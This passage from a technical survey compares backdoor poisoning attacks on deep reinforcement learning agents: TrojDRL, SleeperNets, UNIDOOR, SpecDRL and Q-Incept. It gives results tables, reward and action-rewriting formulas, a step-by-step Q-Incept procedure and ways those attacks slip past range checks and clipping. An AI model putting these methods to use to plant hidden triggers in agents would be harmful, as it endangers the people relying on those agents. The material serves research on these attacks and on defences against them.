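|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge | Merge right | 100% (99.0) | 57.2% (91.4) | 0.2% (100) |
| Car Racing | Turn right | 100% (97.0) | 73.0% (26.6) | 44.1% (98.1) |
| Safety Car | Accelerate | 100% (96.5) | 86.7% (81.3) | 70.6% (83.6) |
| Bitcoin trading | Bet everything on a fall | 100% (100) | 97.5% (100) | 38.8% (100) |
| Breakout | Move right | 100% (100) | 99.8% (97.7) | 99.3% (84.4) |
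| Qbert | Move right | 100% (100) | 98.4% (100) | 47.2% (100) |

SleeperNets improved least on TrojDRL in the two Atari games and in Bitcoin trading. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that the trading agent learned the backdoor easily because it could correct a bad trade the next day. In Highway Merge, one wrong move can end in a collision, so the target action makes the agent lose far more later reward. This fits the example above, where a fixed reward failed because it was too small to outweigh what came later.

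With only three runs per result, some of the averages hide large differences between runs. TrojDRL's 73.0 percent in Car Racing has a standard deviation of 46.7 points, which is consistent with two runs near 100 percent and one near 19 percent. Its agents also earned about a quarter of the normal return, so they could barely drive even without the trigger. An agent that turns right too often everywhere will also turn right when the trigger appears, which raises the measured success rate.

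BadRL's result in Highway Merge has a cause unrelated to timing. Rathbun and colleagues found that the environment has very few states harmful enough for BadRL to poison. The attack therefore used little of its poisoning allowance, and the agent rarely saw the trigger.

### What the test with α = 0 separates

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 removes the later rewards from the first line of the formula, so SleeperNets gives the same $+c$ or $-c$ as TrojDRL at the triggered step. Rathbun and colleagues ran this version in Highway Merge at a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent. With $c = 10$, it reached 83.6 percent attack success, compared with 4.3 percent for TrojDRL. With $c = 40$, it reached 100 percent and TrojDRL reached 57.2 percent, but TrojDRL's agents lost about a tenth of their benign return. The 100 percent for SleeperNets in the main comparison seems to come from runs like these. With $\alpha =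 1$, Rathbun and colleagues tried only $c = 5$ and $c = 10$ in this environment, and the best result was 99.3 percent.

They also varied the poisoning rate, with $c$ fixed at 40. SleeperNets reached 95.1 percent success at a rate of 0.25 percent, while TrojDRL needed ten times that rate to pass 90 percent. At 0.1 percent, neither attack reached 5 percent. (The appendix table with these figures appears to have the rows for TrojDRL and BadRL the wrong way round.)

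When $\alpha$ is 0, SleeperNets still uses hindsight and changes about twice as much reward as TrojDRL, because the second line of the formula still applies. If the false reward is −40 and $\gamma$ is close to 1, the attacker also raises the previous reward by nearly 40, plus the estimated value of the state. Rathbun and colleagues, however, describe the size of the reward changes as equal across the three attacks in this case, and credit the outer loop for the better results.

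SleeperNets may have done better for at least two reasons. The second line keeps the large false rewards from distorting the returns of earlier steps, which would explain why the agents kept their benign return. The other possible reason is that the attacks get their examples of the target action differently. If TrojDRL's agent starts to avoid merging right when the trigger is present, the attacker gets fewer examples of that action to reward. SleeperNets takes its examples from ordinary frames, so it keeps getting them as long as the agent sometimes merges right in those frames. The comparison does not include an attack that edits the record afterwards but uses only $+c$ and $-c$, with no correction to the previous step. Such an attack would show how much the second reason contributes.

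Results from the other environments show that waiting until an episode ends is not enough by itself. The table compares attack success in each environment at the higher of the two values of $c$ that Rathbun and colleagues used there for SleeperNets.

| Environment | $c$ | SleeperNets, α = 0 | SleeperNets, α = 1 | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge | 10 | 83.5% | 99.3% | 4.3% |
| Car Racing | 10 | 22.3% | 100% | 73.0% |
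| Safety Car | 1 | 100% | 100% | 86.7% |
| Bitcoin trading | 0.1 | 99.9% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Breakout | 5 | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Qbert | 5 | 100% | 100% | 98.4% |

In Car Racing, the attack failed unless it subtracted the later rewards. Its access was the same in both cases, and only its use of the record changed. However, the false rewards can grow very large. A victim who looks for outliers may notice them, and a training program that clips rewards may erase them.

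### Do both attacks need the same access?

*SleeperNets*, led by Ethan Rathbun, said that outer-loop attacks need "the same level of adversarial access" as inner-loop attacks. Two years later, *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, also led by Rathbun, described the outer-loop attacker as more pervasive, "often requiring malware with RAM level access" on the victim's machine.

The difference comes from where each paper places the attacker. *SleeperNets* assumes that both kinds of attacker have already broken into the machine that trains the agent, where they can read and change each step as it happens or the finished record of the episode, so the two attacks need much the same access. A cloud provider that runs the whole training for a client is in a similar position.

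An inner-loop attacker does not have to be on that machine, though. TrojDRL's weak attacker works from inside a tampered environment, as does the malicious simulator in the 2026 paper. A simulator sends each observation as the step ends and can't change it afterward. Its developer could store a copy of the whole episode but could not use it to change the victim's record. The later paper is therefore right about access in general, since more people are in a position to carry out an inner-loop attack.

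An attacker can also reach the record without malware. Someone who contributes episodes to an offline training set can edit them with full hindsight before handing them over. In *TrojanentRL*, an attack from *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, the backdoor is in the buffer component itself, so the victim could install it along with the rest of the training software.

Even on the victim's machine, SleeperNets needs some information that TrojDRL does not. The attacker must know or guess the victim's discount factor, which appears in both lines of the reward formula. The attacker in the experiments also stopped poisoning whenever attack success reached 100 percent, which lowered the poisoning rate in Breakout to 0.001 percent. An inner-loop attacker can estimate attack success by watching how the agent responds to the trigger. In an outer-loop attack, the agent never sees the trigger during play,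 so the attacker has to test the current policy separately. The comparison of access in *SleeperNets* does not list the need for this test.

The attacker must also access the record before the agent learns from it. PPO updates the policy after a fixed number of steps, even if an episode is still running, and DQN normally learns throughout the episode. In a long episode, the attacker would have to delay the update or work with only the part recorded so far.

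### Where later attacks fall

In *Angel or Demon*, Ma and colleagues describe two ways to inject a backdoor. In the first, an inner-loop attack, the attacker occasionally puts the trigger into the environment, watches the agent's action and changes the reward if the action matches the target. In the second, the attacker tampers with a small share of the records stored in the buffer, typically less than 1 percent. This resembles an outer-loop attack because write access to the buffer lets the attacker take into account how the episode ended, but the attacker can edit a single stored step without knowing that.

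In UNIDOOR, by Ma and colleagues, the attacker uses hindsight over many episodes instead of within one. The attacker edits single steps in the buffer, setting the reward to plus or minus a chosen amount, and adjusts that amount during training. After an initial period without poisoning, the attacker raises the amount until the agent learns the backdoor, then narrows the range of amounts to try. For example, if the range is 1 to 9, the current amount is 5 and the agent is getting worse at its ordinary task, the attacker lowers the top of the range to 5 and tries 3.

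To make these adjustments, the attacker estimates the agent's task performance from the rewards in the buffer, and estimates attack success by showing the agent the trigger and checking whether it takes the target action. UNIDOOR therefore changes observations during an episode and changes the record later. Ma and colleagues call its assumptions less restrictive than those of earlier attacks, because the attacker need not know the victim's learning algorithm, network or settings. In that respect, UNIDOOR requires less than SleeperNets. But it requires more access to the buffer than TrojDRL's weak attacker, which can work without any.

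Ma and colleagues tested UNIDOOR on 11 tasks, some with more than one learning algorithm. With a single backdoor, its attack success rate averaged 85.0 percent, compared with 57.6 percent for TrojDRL and 29.8 percent for BadRL. They used only the reward rules of the earlier attacks and kept the rest of the set-up the same. The results therefore favour adjusting the reward during training, but they do not compare inner-loop with outer-loop access. The comparison also did not include SleeperNets.

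SpecDRL, introduced in *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2026), is closer to SleeperNets. SleeperNets picks the steps to poison at random, but SpecDRL uses the record of the episode to find the most influential ones. It measures influence by the rewards that followed each step, which an attacker can know only afterward, and by the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between the value predicted for a state and the reward received plus the discounted value predicted for the next state. SpecDRL also limits how far its false rewards can shift the agent's value estimates. It achieved nearly 100 percent attack success in 12 Atari environments. That figure alone is weak evidence that hindsight helps, since TrojDRL already exceeded 98 percent in both Atari games of the *SleeperNets* comparison.

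An experiment labelled "outer-loop" may not test hindsight. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), which presents a defence for reinforcement learning programs that manage mobile networks, classifies TrojDRL and BadRL as inner-loop attacks and SleeperNets as an outer-loop one. But its version of SleeperNets calculates each false reward from the current step alone, so an inner-loop attacker could calculate the same rewards while the episode was running.

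## If rewards must stay within their normal range, is control of rewards or of actions enough?

Control of rewards is not enough in some tasks. If false rewards must stay within the normal range, an attacker can't offset the loss when the target action greatly reduces the agent's later reward. Forcing the agent to take the action, as TrojDRL does, does not solve this problem. Control of actions helps more when the attacker uses it to change the apparent consequences of each action, as theoretical work on policy replacement explains.

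### Clipping and the range check

Many training programs process rewards before the agent learns from them. Mnih and colleagues, for example, kept their Atari agents' rewards between −1 and 1. If an attacker changes a reward to 40 in such a program, the agent may learn from a reward of 1 instead.

Clipping works only if it happens after the attacker changes the reward. A tampered emulator falsifies the score before the victim's code clips it, but malware that edits the buffer may do so after clipping. Rescaling protects less than clipping, because dividing all rewards by the same number shrinks all returns by the same factor and leaves the best action unchanged. Rescaling stops an attack only if it also compresses extreme values.

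A victim can also look for impossible rewards. In their paper on inception attacks, Rathbun and colleagues give this check:

$$D(r_t) = \begin{cases} \text{adversarial} & \text{if } r_t < \inf[R] \text{ or } r_t > \sup[R] \\ \text{benign} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\inf[R]$ and $\sup[R]$ are the lower and upper limits of the untampered task's rewards. A true reward never falls outside them, so the check raises no false alarms. In Qbert, where true rewards lie between 0 and 1, TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced false rewards from −5 to +6. The check would also catch a false reward of −1, which Mnih and colleagues' clipping would leave unchanged. But the victim must know these limits and apply the check to the final rewards the agent learns from.

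### A target action that costs 99 points

Rathbun and colleagues use a task with a single decision to show how much this limit weakens an attacker. In the start state, the ordinary action leads to a reward of +1 at every later step, without end. The target action ends the episode with nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, the ordinary action is worth

$$0.99 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^3 + \dots = \frac{0.99}{1 - 0.99} = 99$$

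Suppose the attacker adds the trigger to the start state and sets the immediate reward to $+c$ for the target action and $-c$ for the ordinary one. The target action is then worth $c$ and the ordinary action $-c + 99$. The target action is better only if

$$c > -c + 99, \quad \text{that is,} \quad c > 49.5$$

The attacker therefore needs false rewards about 50 times as large as any real one. With a discount factor of 0.999, the threshold rises to 499.5. SleeperNets doesn't require a large $c$, but its formula still produces a large reward. With $c = 1$, it gives the ordinary action a reward of $-1 - 99 = -100$.

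If false rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the attacker's best option is to give 1 for the target action and 0 for the ordinary one. The target action is then worth 1, while the ordinary action is worth 99.

The false rewards for two actions can differ by no more than the width of the permitted range. With rewards between 0 and 1, an attacker who changes only rewards in triggered states can therefore implant an action only if it lowers the agent's later return by less than one point.

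### Why forcing the target action doesn't raise its value

TrojDRL's strong attacker makes the agent take the target action at some triggered steps. Rathbun and colleagues describe the resulting behaviour in a triggered state $s_p$ as

$$\pi_\rho^+(s_p, a) = \rho\,\mathbb{1}[a = a^+] + (1-\rho)\,\pi(s_p, a)$$

where $\rho$ is the probability that the attacker forces the action, and $\mathbb{1}[a = a^+]$ is 1 for the target action and 0 for any other. If the agent would choose the target action 1 percent of the time and $\rho$ is 0.5, it takes that action 50.5 percent of the time.

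Forcing the agent to take the target action doesn't change what happens afterward. In the example, the episode still ends and the agent still receives at most 1, so the target action is worth 1 and the other action 99, with or without forcing. The extra attempts may even help the agent learn that the target action is a bad choice.

This argument assumes that the learning algorithm records the action the environment executed, as it does in TrojDRL. If it recorded the agent's own choice instead, the attacker could change how valuable that choice appears.

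### Results with capped rewards

Rathbun and colleagues tested TrojDRL and SleeperNets on PPO agents in seven environments. They kept each false reward between the lowest and highest true rewards the attacker had seen so far. TrojDRL could force actions, while SleeperNets changed only observations and rewards. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over five training runs, at two poisoning rates.

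| Environment | Target action | Poisoning rates | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert | Move right | 0.1%, 0.3% | 20.0%, 55.6% | 15.4%, 22.5% |
| Frogger | Move down | 0.1%, 0.3% | 45.9%, 0.0% | 44.0%, 4.4% |
| Pacman | Do nothing | 0.1%, 0.3% | 42.7%, 11.3% | 48.9%, 13.5% |
| Breakout | Do nothing | 0.05%, 0.1% | 100%, 100% | 99.1%, 99.3% |
| CAGE-2 (defending a computer network) | Do nothing | 0.5%, 1% | 0.0%, 0.1% | 0.0%, 5.6% |
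| Highway Merge | Merge right | 7.5%, 10% | 1.5%, 1.5% | 3.3%, 1.2% |
| Safety Car | Accelerate | 0.05%, 0.1% | 84.0%, 87.0% | 53.4%, 54.0% |

The cap made the greatest difference in Highway Merge, where SleeperNets had reached 100 percent at a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent without the cap but failed even at 10 percent with it. Rathbun and colleagues point out that this environment gives only positive rewards, so the attacker can't punish the agent for ignoring the trigger, while merging right still loses the agent a lot of reward.

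Breakout is at the other extreme. A player can often stand still for several steps without losing anything, so even a small false reward can outweigh any loss. Kiourti and colleagues found that their Breakout attack needed the −1 reward for other actions, but this is not a contradiction, because their target action was moving right and they trained with a different algorithm.

A higher poisoning rate did not reliably improve the attacks, and both did worse in Frogger and Pacman. Forcing actions also gave no consistent advantage, although the table cannot isolate its effect because TrojDRL and SleeperNets differ in too many other ways.

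SleeperNets' reward formula may have weakened the attack. Suppose the agent takes the target action and then earns later rewards worth 3. With $c = 1$, the formula gives the target action a reward of $1 - 3 = -2$, which is raised to 0 if rewards have a lower limit of 0. Any other action also gets 0, so the false reward no longer favours the target action. Q-Incept, which Rathbun and colleagues propose in the same paper, matched or beat both attacks in every environment by also rewriting stored actions.

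### What bounded rewards rule out in policy replacement

Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, asked a similar question about policy replacement. Their attacker sits between the agent and the environment and can change both the action the agent sends and the reward it gets back. The agent doesn't know about the change and credits the result to the action it chose. The attacker wants the target policy to look strictly better than any alternative, in every state and at every step.

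The results depend on the rule that the attacker may change an action or a reward only when the agent departs from the target policy. This keeps the number of changes small, because a successful attack makes the agent follow the target policy almost all the time. If the attacker also had to falsify the steps where the agent follows that policy, it would have to keep making changes indefinitely.

Rangi and colleagues prove that, under this rule, reward changes alone cannot succeed in some tasks with rewards between 0 and 1, and that the same is true of action changes alone. Their proof uses one small task for both results, with two states, here called A and B, and two steps per episode.

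| State | Action | Average reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stay | 0.25 | A |
| A | Switch | 1 | B |
| B | Stay | 0.6 | B |
| B | Switch | 1 | A |

The target policy is to stay at every step. Starting from A, it earns 0.25 twice, for a total of 0.5. The attacker has to make this look better than switching to B and then staying there, which actually earns 1.6.

An attacker who controls only rewards can cut the switching reward to 0. But after switching, the agent stays in B, as the target policy prescribes, so the rule prevents the attacker from lowering the 0.6 the agent earns there. Switching therefore still earns at least 0.6, which is more than 0.5.

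An attacker who controls only actions can replace "switch" with "stay". The agent then remains in A and earns 0.5, exactly as if it had chosen to stay. This tie falls short of the attacker's aim because the agent has no reason to prefer the target action. An action-only attacker can always force a tie by replacing every other action with the target action, but can make the agent prefer the target only if there is a worse action to substitute.

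With control of both, the attacker replaces "switch" with "stay" and sets its reward to 0. The agent remains in A and earns 0.25 at the second step, for a total of 0.25 instead of the 0.5 it would have earned by choosing to stay. Because the replacement gives both choices the same future, a small difference in immediate reward is enough to make staying better. Rangi and colleagues prove that this combination works for any target policy whose actions all have a positive average reward. The attacker needs no knowledge of the environment.

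If rewards have no limits, controlling rewards alone is enough. In the example, a false reward of −0.2 for switching brings the total for switching to $-0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4$, which is below 0.5. An attacker who doesn't know the task can estimate its average rewards during training. Whenever the agent departs from the target policy, the attacker subtracts enough from the reward to cover the worst case.

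### What the attacks cost

The cost bounds depend on regret, the difference between the total reward of the best policy and the total reward the agent collects while learning. Rangi and colleagues consider learning algorithms whose regret over $T$ episodes grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$.

Under the combined attack, each departure from the target policy costs the agent at least $\mu_{\min}$, the smallest average reward of any target action. An agent with low regret can't make many such departures, and the attacker changes something only when it does. The number of changed actions and the total change in rewards are therefore both at most of the order

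$$\frac{\sqrt{T}\,H^{k}}{\mu_{\min}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $k$ is a constant that depends on the learning algorithm. With 100 times as many episodes, the attacker needs about ten times as many changes, so the share of falsified steps falls. The cost with unlimited rewards also grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$. No attack on bounded rewards can do fundamentally better against every such algorithm, because at least one, BARBAR-RL, learns the true task despite a smaller amount of tampering.

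### Which tasks resist reward changes

The impossibility results concern the worst case and do not show that reward changes usually fail. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for individual tasks that are linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of a set of features.

The test searches for false rewards that make each target action better than every alternative by a margin $\epsilon$, while keeping the false rewards within a bound and leaving the rewards for following the target policy unchanged. If the largest possible margin is positive, an attacker can succeed with an amount of tampering that grows more slowly than the length of training. If it is zero or negative, the task is "intrinsically robust", meaning that the tampering needed grows in proportion to the length of training,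 even against an ordinary learning algorithm with no defences.

This test requires success only in states that the target policy visits, which can change the result. Suppose every episode in the two-state task starts in A. The target policy never reaches B, so the attacker can set all rewards there to 0. Switching then earns 0 in total, less than the 0.5 from staying in A. Rangi and colleagues' stricter definition rules this out because it also requires the target policy to be best in B.

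Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also applied the test to deep reinforcement learning environments, using linear approximations learned from data. Environments the test classed as vulnerable were much easier to poison than those it classed as robust. However, the guarantee covers only the approximation and may not hold for the original environment.

### Attacks that change only actions

*Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021) studies attackers who cannot change rewards at all. In one of its attacks, the exchange attack, the attacker swaps two actions, so the environment executes the target action when the agent chooses the best action, and the best action when the agent chooses the target action. The agent learns to choose the target action because good results seem to follow from it.

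The exchange attack works even if the target policy is the worst possible one, provided the task has a single best policy. But the attacker must know that policy and keep intervening whenever the agent chooses the target action, so the number of changes can grow in proportion to the length of training.

A cheaper attack leaves the target action alone and replaces other actions with the one that would do worst if the agent followed the target policy afterwards. It requires the target action to be better than at least one alternative in every state and at every step. If the agent's regret is at most $\mathcal{R}(T)$, with $T$ here counting steps, and the attacker always uses the worst action, the expected number of changes is at most

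$$\frac{\mathcal{R}(T)}{\Delta_{\min}}$$

where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest gap in value between the target action and the worst one. Rangi and colleagues' two-state task fails the requirement, since staying in A is the worst first move. The attacker has nothing worse to substitute, which is why action changes alone end in a tie.

Liu and Lai also designed a version, LCB-H, for an attacker who knows neither the environment nor the learning algorithm. When the agent departs from the target policy, the attacker usually substitutes the target action and uses the results to estimate each action's value. In one of every $H$ departures on average, the attacker instead substitutes the action that looks worst so far, allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. In a simulated task with ten states, five actions and a billion ten-step episodes, the number of changes grew only logarithmically against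 three learning algorithms. Liu and Lai ensured that the target policies in this test met the requirement by excluding the worst action when choosing them.

The limits also apply when several agents learn together. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) shows that in some games, an attacker who changes only rewards or only actions cannot succeed efficiently, even with full knowledge of the game. An attacker who changes both can succeed efficiently without that knowledge.

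### What carries over to backdoors

Bounded rewards have the same weakness in backdoor attacks as in policy replacement, because a limited reward at one step can't outweigh a large loss later. Rathbun and colleagues prove this for backdoors with a single-decision task, without relying on the policy replacement theorems.

The rule against interfering with the target action matters in policy replacement because the agent is meant to follow the target policy in every state. It does not apply to backdoor attacks, where the attacker intervenes only in triggered states and the poisoning rate already limits how often these occur. At a fixed poisoning rate, the amount of poisoning grows in proportion to the length of training, which backdoor researchers accept as long as the rate is low.

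This makes the exchange attack more useful for backdoors than for policy replacement. If the attacker in the single-decision task swaps the two actions whenever the trigger is present, choosing the target action leads to a return of 99 and choosing the ordinary one leads to 0, and no reward is false. After deployment, nobody swaps the actions, so the agent chooses the target action when it sees the trigger and gets a return of 0. Liu and Lai consider it a drawback that the exchange attack doesn't lower the agent's reward during training, but for a backdoor attacker it is an advantage because normal rewards help hide the attack.

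Rangi and colleagues' combined attack could also work in triggered states. If the agent chose the ordinary action, the attacker would execute the target action instead and give a reward of 0. If the agent chose the target action, the attacker would give a reward of 1. The target action would therefore earn more, and the attacker would not need to know the best action. But every triggered episode would end at once, which would lower the agent's return during training and might attract attention.

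TrojDRL's strong attacker controls both the executed action and what the learning algorithm receives, which is enough access for either method. Its failures under capped rewards therefore come from how it uses that access. Attackers don't always need to control rewards, since Daze, an attack by a malicious simulator, neither reads nor changes them.

The bounds on how much manipulation an attack needs apply least well to deep reinforcement learning backdoors. They assume a learning algorithm with a proven limit on its regret, and Liu and Lai's 2021 results cover only tasks with finitely many states and actions. Deep networks trained with PPO or DQN have no such guarantee, so the bounds can't predict the poisoning rate that a backdoor in an Atari agent would need. The theorems also don't cover stealth, because an attacker who replaces the policy has no ordinary behaviour to preserve.

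## What can an attacker do by rewriting the actions stored in training data?

An attacker who rewrites stored actions can give the target action credit for a good result that another action produced. This works even when false rewards must stay within the normal range. *Adversarial Inception for Bounded Backdoor Poisoning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) introduced the method with an attack called Q-Incept, and Rathbun and colleagues presented an expanded version at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. Q-Incept's success rate exceeded 90 percent in six of the seven environments tested. However, it still reads and changes rewards, and it needs the same deep access to the victim's machine as SleeperNets.

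### Crediting the target action with another action's result

Suppose a Breakout agent moves left and saves the ball, which then breaks a brick. After the episode, the attacker draws the trigger on the stored frame in which the agent moved left and changes the stored action from "left" to the target action, "right". The rest of the record still contains the saved ball and broken brick, so the learning algorithm credits them to moving right in a frame with the trigger, even though moving left produced them.

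TrojDRL's strong attacker would instead have made the agent move right. The table compares the two cases.

| | Forced action (TrojDRL) | Rewritten action (Q-Incept) |
|---|---|---|
| Action the agent selects | Left | Left |
| Action the environment executes | Right | Left |
| Action in the training data | Right | Right |
| Result in the training data | The agent loses the ball | The agent saves the ball |

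Rewriting changes the target action's apparent consequences, whereas forcing does not. In the single-decision task with capped rewards, the target action is now worth $1 + 99 = 100$, compared with 99 for the ordinary action.

A rewritten move is also never played, so anyone watching the training run sees normal play. A forced move, by contrast, can lose a ball or crash a car during training, and the victim may see it happen. The only evidence of rewriting is in the stored data, where the paddle moves left between two frames although the recorded action is "right". Rathbun and colleagues argue that to detect this, a victim would have to know and analyse how actions relate to states in the task.

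### Q-Incept step by step

The attacker has to recognise good moves before relabelling them. BadRL's attacker does this with a network trained beforehand on the same task. Q-Incept's attacker trains a DQN, $\hat{Q}$, during the victim's training, using the victim's untampered play as data. It starts poisoning only after 4 to 10 percent of the training run, depending on the environment, because $\hat{Q}$ would be little better than random before then.

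From then on, the attacker does the following each time the agent finishes an episode:

1. Update the lowest and highest true rewards seen so far, $\hat{L}$ and $\hat{U}$.
2. Score every step with $F(s_t,a_t) = \hat{Q}(s_t,a_t) - \mathbb{E}[\hat{Q}(s',a')]$, where the second term is the average value over the steps that the agent visits.
3. Choose a share $\beta$ of the steps, where $\beta$ is the poisoning rate, and favour those with scores far from zero in either direction.
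4. Draw the trigger on the stored observation of each chosen step.
5. If the score is positive, replace the stored action with the target action.
6. Set the reward to $\hat{U}$ if the stored action is now the target action, and to $\hat{L}$ if it is not.
7. Correct the reward of the preceding step.
8. Let the victim's algorithm learn from the altered episode, and update $\hat{Q}$.

In step 3, the attacker weights each step by $e^{|F|}$. If three steps scored 2, −1 and 0, the attacker would pick them with probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The attacker also uses steps with very low scores, leaving their actions unchanged and setting the reward to the minimum so that the agent learns that actions other than the target turn out badly when the trigger is present.

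The false reward in step 6 passes the victim's range check because it is a value that the task has really produced. Step 7 stops that reward from distorting the return of the step before:

$$r_{t-1} \leftarrow \text{clip}\left(r_{t-1} - \gamma\,(r_t - r_t^{\text{old}}),\ \hat{L},\ \hat{U}\right)$$

Here $r_t$ is the false reward and $r_t^{\text{old}}$ the true one. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the attacker has raised $r_t$ from 0 to 1. The preceding reward should then fall by 0.9. If it was 1, it becomes 0.1 and the preceding step keeps its true return. If it was 0, it is already at the minimum, so clipping cancels the correction and the preceding step's return is 0.9 too high. In Atari games, where most steps score nothing, clipping must often cancel the correction. The effect is probably small because the attacker poisons so few steps.

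### What the two theorems guarantee

Rathbun and colleagues prove two results about an idealised version of the attack. In its falsified task, $M'$, each new state carries the trigger with probability $\beta$. If the agent chooses the target action in a triggered state, the environment executes the best action instead:

$$\phi(s_p, a) = \begin{cases} \arg\max_{a'} Q^{M'}_{\pi}(s, a') & \text{if } a = a^+ \\ a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

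Here $s_p$ is the state $s$ with the trigger added. If a Breakout agent chose "right", the paddle would make the best available move, and any other choice would take effect normally.

The idealised attack also increases the reward for the target action by as much as $(\hat{r}-L)/\gamma$ and reduces the reward for any other action by as much as $(U-\hat{r})/\gamma$, where $\hat{r}$ is the preceding reward and $L$ and $U$ are the task's lower and upper reward limits. These are the largest changes that a correction to the preceding reward can cancel. For example, if the preceding reward is 0.3 and the minimum is 0, the correction can lower it by at most 0.3, which offsets a bonus of $0.3/\gamma$ one step later.

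According to the first theorem, the target action is the best choice in every triggered state, whatever policy the agent follows:

$$\arg\max_a Q^{M'}_{\pi}(s_p, a) = a^+$$

The target action leads to the best available outcome, plus a bonus that is never negative. The proof therefore shows that no other action is better, but it allows ties. If the preceding and current rewards are both at the minimum, as they are in most frames of Breakout, the bonus and the penalty are zero and the target action ties with the best ordinary one. Q-Incept's stronger rule, which always uses the highest or lowest reward seen, breaks such ties. Rathbun and colleagues found that it improved attack success and left benign return at a similar level.

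The second theorem, which concerns stealth, states that a policy is optimal in the ordinary states of $M'$ if and only if it is optimal in the original task, $M$. The substitution doesn't help an agent that already acts optimally, because the environment executes the action the agent would have chosen anyway. The substitution can improve a weaker agent's results, but not beyond those of an optimal agent. An agent that learns the best policy for $M'$ therefore also performs optimally in the original task.

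The converse holds only under a condition that the proof omits. A policy can play perfectly without the trigger and still choose a harmful action other than the target when the trigger appears. Such a policy is not optimal in $M'$. The attack does not rely on the converse, but it does rely on the victim's algorithm finding the best policy, which deep reinforcement learning cannot guarantee.

### From changed transitions to changed records

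In the theoretical $M'$, the agent chooses the target action and the environment executes a good one. Q-Incept's attacker cannot build $M'$, because the environment has already executed every action by the time the attacker gets access to the record. Instead, when the agent executes a good action, the attacker records it as the target action. The resulting training data looks much the same as data from $M'$, with a trigger, the target action and a good result.

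The match is imperfect, partly because $M'$ always substitutes the best action, while Q-Incept depends on the agent having made a good move and on $\hat{Q}$ identifying it as good. The score compares an action's value with the average over all the steps the agent visits, not with the alternatives in the same state. A bad move in a very favourable state can therefore score above zero, and the best move in a very unfavourable state can score below it.

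Q-Incept's choice of which steps to relabel also biases the data. In $M'$, actions other than the target keep their true consequences, good or bad. Q-Incept relabels the steps with good results as the target action, so mostly bad results remain under the other actions. This favours the target action more strongly than the theory requires. The bias runs the other way when the agent chose the target action and the step scored below zero, because the record keeps the poor result, although with the highest reward. The theorems explain why relabelling should work, but they do not cover the algorithm that Rathbun and colleagues tested.

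An attacker who controls executed actions could build $M'$ more directly by letting the agent choose the target action and sending the best action to the environment instead. In later work on malicious simulators, Rathbun and colleagues also separate chosen actions from executed ones during the episode, so the attacker doesn't need to edit a record.

### The probability that PPO stores with each action

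PPO adds a complication, because a PPO program usually stores one more number at each step: the probability that the policy gave to the action when the agent took it. During the update, the algorithm divides the action's current probability by the stored one:

$$w_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(s_t, a_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(s_t, a_t)}$$

For an action with a positive advantage, the clipping rule removes the incentive to raise this ratio above a limit, commonly 1.2. Q-Incept's pseudocode changes the observation, action and reward, but the stored probability does not appear in it. If the attacker leaves that probability unchanged, it is still the probability of the original action, given the observation without the trigger.

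Suppose the agent moved left with probability 0.9, the attacker changes the stored action to "right", and the policy currently gives "right" a probability of 0.05 when the trigger is present. If the attacker leaves 0.9 in the record, PPO's probability ratio starts at $0.05/0.9 \approx 0.056$ instead of 1, so the gradient that raises the probability of "right" starts at about an eighteenth of its usual size. Clipping never stops the increase, because the ratio would reach the limit of 1.2 only at a probability of 1.08. If the attacker stores 0.05 instead, the gradient starts at its usual size, and clipping stops the increase once the probability passes 0.06.

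The attack could plausibly work either way, but the two options require different access. To calculate the 0.05, the attacker must run the victim's current policy on the triggered frame, which requires read access to the network. Leaving the 0.9 in place avoids this but creates a mismatch that the victim could find by recalculating the stored probabilities before the first update. Many PPO programs also store the critic's prediction for each frame, and the attacker faces the same choice for that value.

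DQN stores no action probabilities, but a step that the attacker falsifies early in training may become less effective while it stays in the replay buffer, because the policy and $\hat{Q}$ keep changing. When Rathbun and colleagues attacked DQN agents on Qbert, they therefore altered records after the algorithm had drawn them from the buffer. To do this, an attacker must intercept every training batch or keep a list of the falsified records and go on revising them. At a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent, attack success was 92.6 percent and the agents scored 14,092 points without the trigger. At a rate of 1 percent, attack success was 88.5 percent and the score was 13,574. A clean agent scored 13,724.

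### Results with capped rewards

The table adds Q-Incept to the capped-reward comparison of SleeperNets and TrojDRL on PPO agents. For each environment, it lists Q-Incept's attack success at the higher of the two poisoning rates, next to the better result from the two earlier attacks.

| Environment | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept | Better earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% (SleeperNets) |
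| Frogger | 0.3% | over 90% | 4.4% (TrojDRL) |
| Pacman | 0.3% | over 90% | 13.5% (TrojDRL) |
| Breakout | 0.3% | 100% | 100% (SleeperNets) |
| CAGE-2 | 1% | 93.2% | 5.6% (TrojDRL) |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% (SleeperNets) |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 84.0% (SleeperNets) |

The Breakout rate is the one Rathbun and colleagues give with their training curves. SleeperNets' Safety Car result comes from the first version of the paper. That version lists the Qbert results under a rate of 0.03 percent, apparently a misprint for 0.3 percent.

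Larger false rewards cannot explain Q-Incept's lead over TrojDRL. Rathbun and colleagues set TrojDRL's reward constant to 100 and then applied the cap, so TrojDRL also gave the highest permitted reward for the target action and the lowest for any other. The two attacks still differed in how they changed actions, when the attacker acted, which steps the attacker chose, and whether the attacker corrected the preceding reward.

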